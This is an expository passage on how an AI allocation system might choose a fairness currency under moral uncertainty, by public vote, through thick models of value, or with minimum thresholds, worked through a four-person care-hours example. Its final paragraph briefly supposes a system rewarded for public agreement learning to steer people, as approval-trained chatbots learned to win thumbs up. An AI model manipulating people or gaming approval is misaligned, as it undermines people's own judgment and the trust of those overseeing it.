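A designer who is unsure which currency is right could treat this like uncertainty about facts and weight each theory by how likely it is to be true. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

Suppose the designer thinks that either welfare or functioning is the right currency, is sure that maximin is the right rule, and gives welfare a probability of p. The system then maximises

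p × (lowest welfare) + (1 − p) × (lowest functioning)

| Probability of welfare | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Lowest welfare | Lowest functioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | 280 | 280 | 560 | 140 | 280 | 140 |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | 210 | 420 | 420 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Below 1/3 | 252 | 504 | 252 | 252 | 126 | 252 |

The division in the middle row is an appealing compromise because nobody falls below 210 on either currency. But a designer who is 51% confident in welfare gets the same division as one who is certain of it. If that confidence drops to 49%, 140 hours move from Cleo to Ben, yet few people could honestly say whether they were 49% or 51% confident.

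Using these weights also means assuming that one unit of welfare, if welfare is the right currency, matters as much as one unit of functioning would if functioning were the right currency. Suppose the designer is 60% confident in welfare, which puts the system in the top row. If someone measures functioning in units half the size, all its figures double and the system switches to the middle row, although neither the people nor the designer's opinions have changed. Rescaling the theories so that their scores vary equally across the options would prevent this, but the result would then depend on which options the designer had included, as with Dev's rewards.

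### Leaving the choice to the public

Sen, Roemer and Lundgard all leave part of the choice to the public. Manski goes further and argues that the planner's objective should express people's own preferences about distribution, including any preference for equality. He quotes the usual reason for excluding such preferences, that the allocation would then depend on how much goodwill or malice people feel toward one another. Dworkin's example of the racist shows why this dependence matters.

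A simple vote would serve Ben badly, because he would get no extra hours for his impairment. Suppose the four people choose between equal welfare, equal hours and equal functioning, and each wants as many hours as possible. Equal hours beats either alternative by three votes to one, because Ana and Dev do best under it, and Cleo and Ben each prefer it to the other's favourite.

Deliberation is supposed to differ from voting because people have to give reasons. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that the usual ways of representing what people want omit their reasons. A preference ordering records that one group ranks free speech above moderation and another ranks it below, but not that the first group values free speech because it helps people find the truth. It also mixes lasting values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. They think the written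 principles developers give to language models are little better, because the text lacks the structure needed for reliable reasoning.

"Full-Stack Alignment" proposes "thick models of value", which would record what people value, why, and how their values support one another, without prescribing what anyone should value. The models are meant for both AI systems and institutions. In the paper's example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement statistics in the recommender system, daily active users in the company and quarterly revenue in the market. The paper also expresses hope that AI could speed up democratic regulation, which now takes years to respond.

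Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. It could improve a debate about Ben's hours by recording why he wants more of them, for example to see his friends. But somebody must still decide how much each person's reasons count when dividing the 1,260 hours.

A more modest option builds on the limits on harm that Wojtowicz and colleagues considered in 2026. A public could choose one currency to distribute and set a minimum for another. If it chose to distribute hours equally but guaranteed everyone 200 units of functioning, Ben would get 400 hours and the others about 287 each. People can understand and dispute a minimum more easily than a set of weights.

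The system should not control the public debate. If it ran the discussion and were rewarded when people agreed, it could learn to steer them, much as the chatbots trained on approval learned to win a thumbs up. Principles can also conflict even when the public approves of them. If citizens endorse both unanimity and transfers from those with more of everything, the system can still take Nora and Omar through the four plans in a cycle, so the citizens also have to decide which principle takes priority.
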